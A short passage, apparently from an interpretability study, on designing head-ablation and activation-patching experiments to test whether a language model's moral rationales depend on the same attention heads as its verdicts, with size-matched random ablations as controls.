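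The removal also has to change the verdict enough for an unchanged rationale to be informative. Taking out the ten located heads typically removes about a fifth of the preference, so a model that judged an act wrong will usually still do so, and an unchanged rationale would be unsurprising in any of the three arrangements. Researchers could remove larger sets until the verdict gap had fallen by half, or copy in the heads' activity from the opposite version of the pair, which pushes the verdict towards its opposite instead of only weakening it. They should adjust the random sets to reduce the verdict gap by the same amount. If the located heads then weakened the rationale more than those sets did, general damage would be an unlikely explanation.
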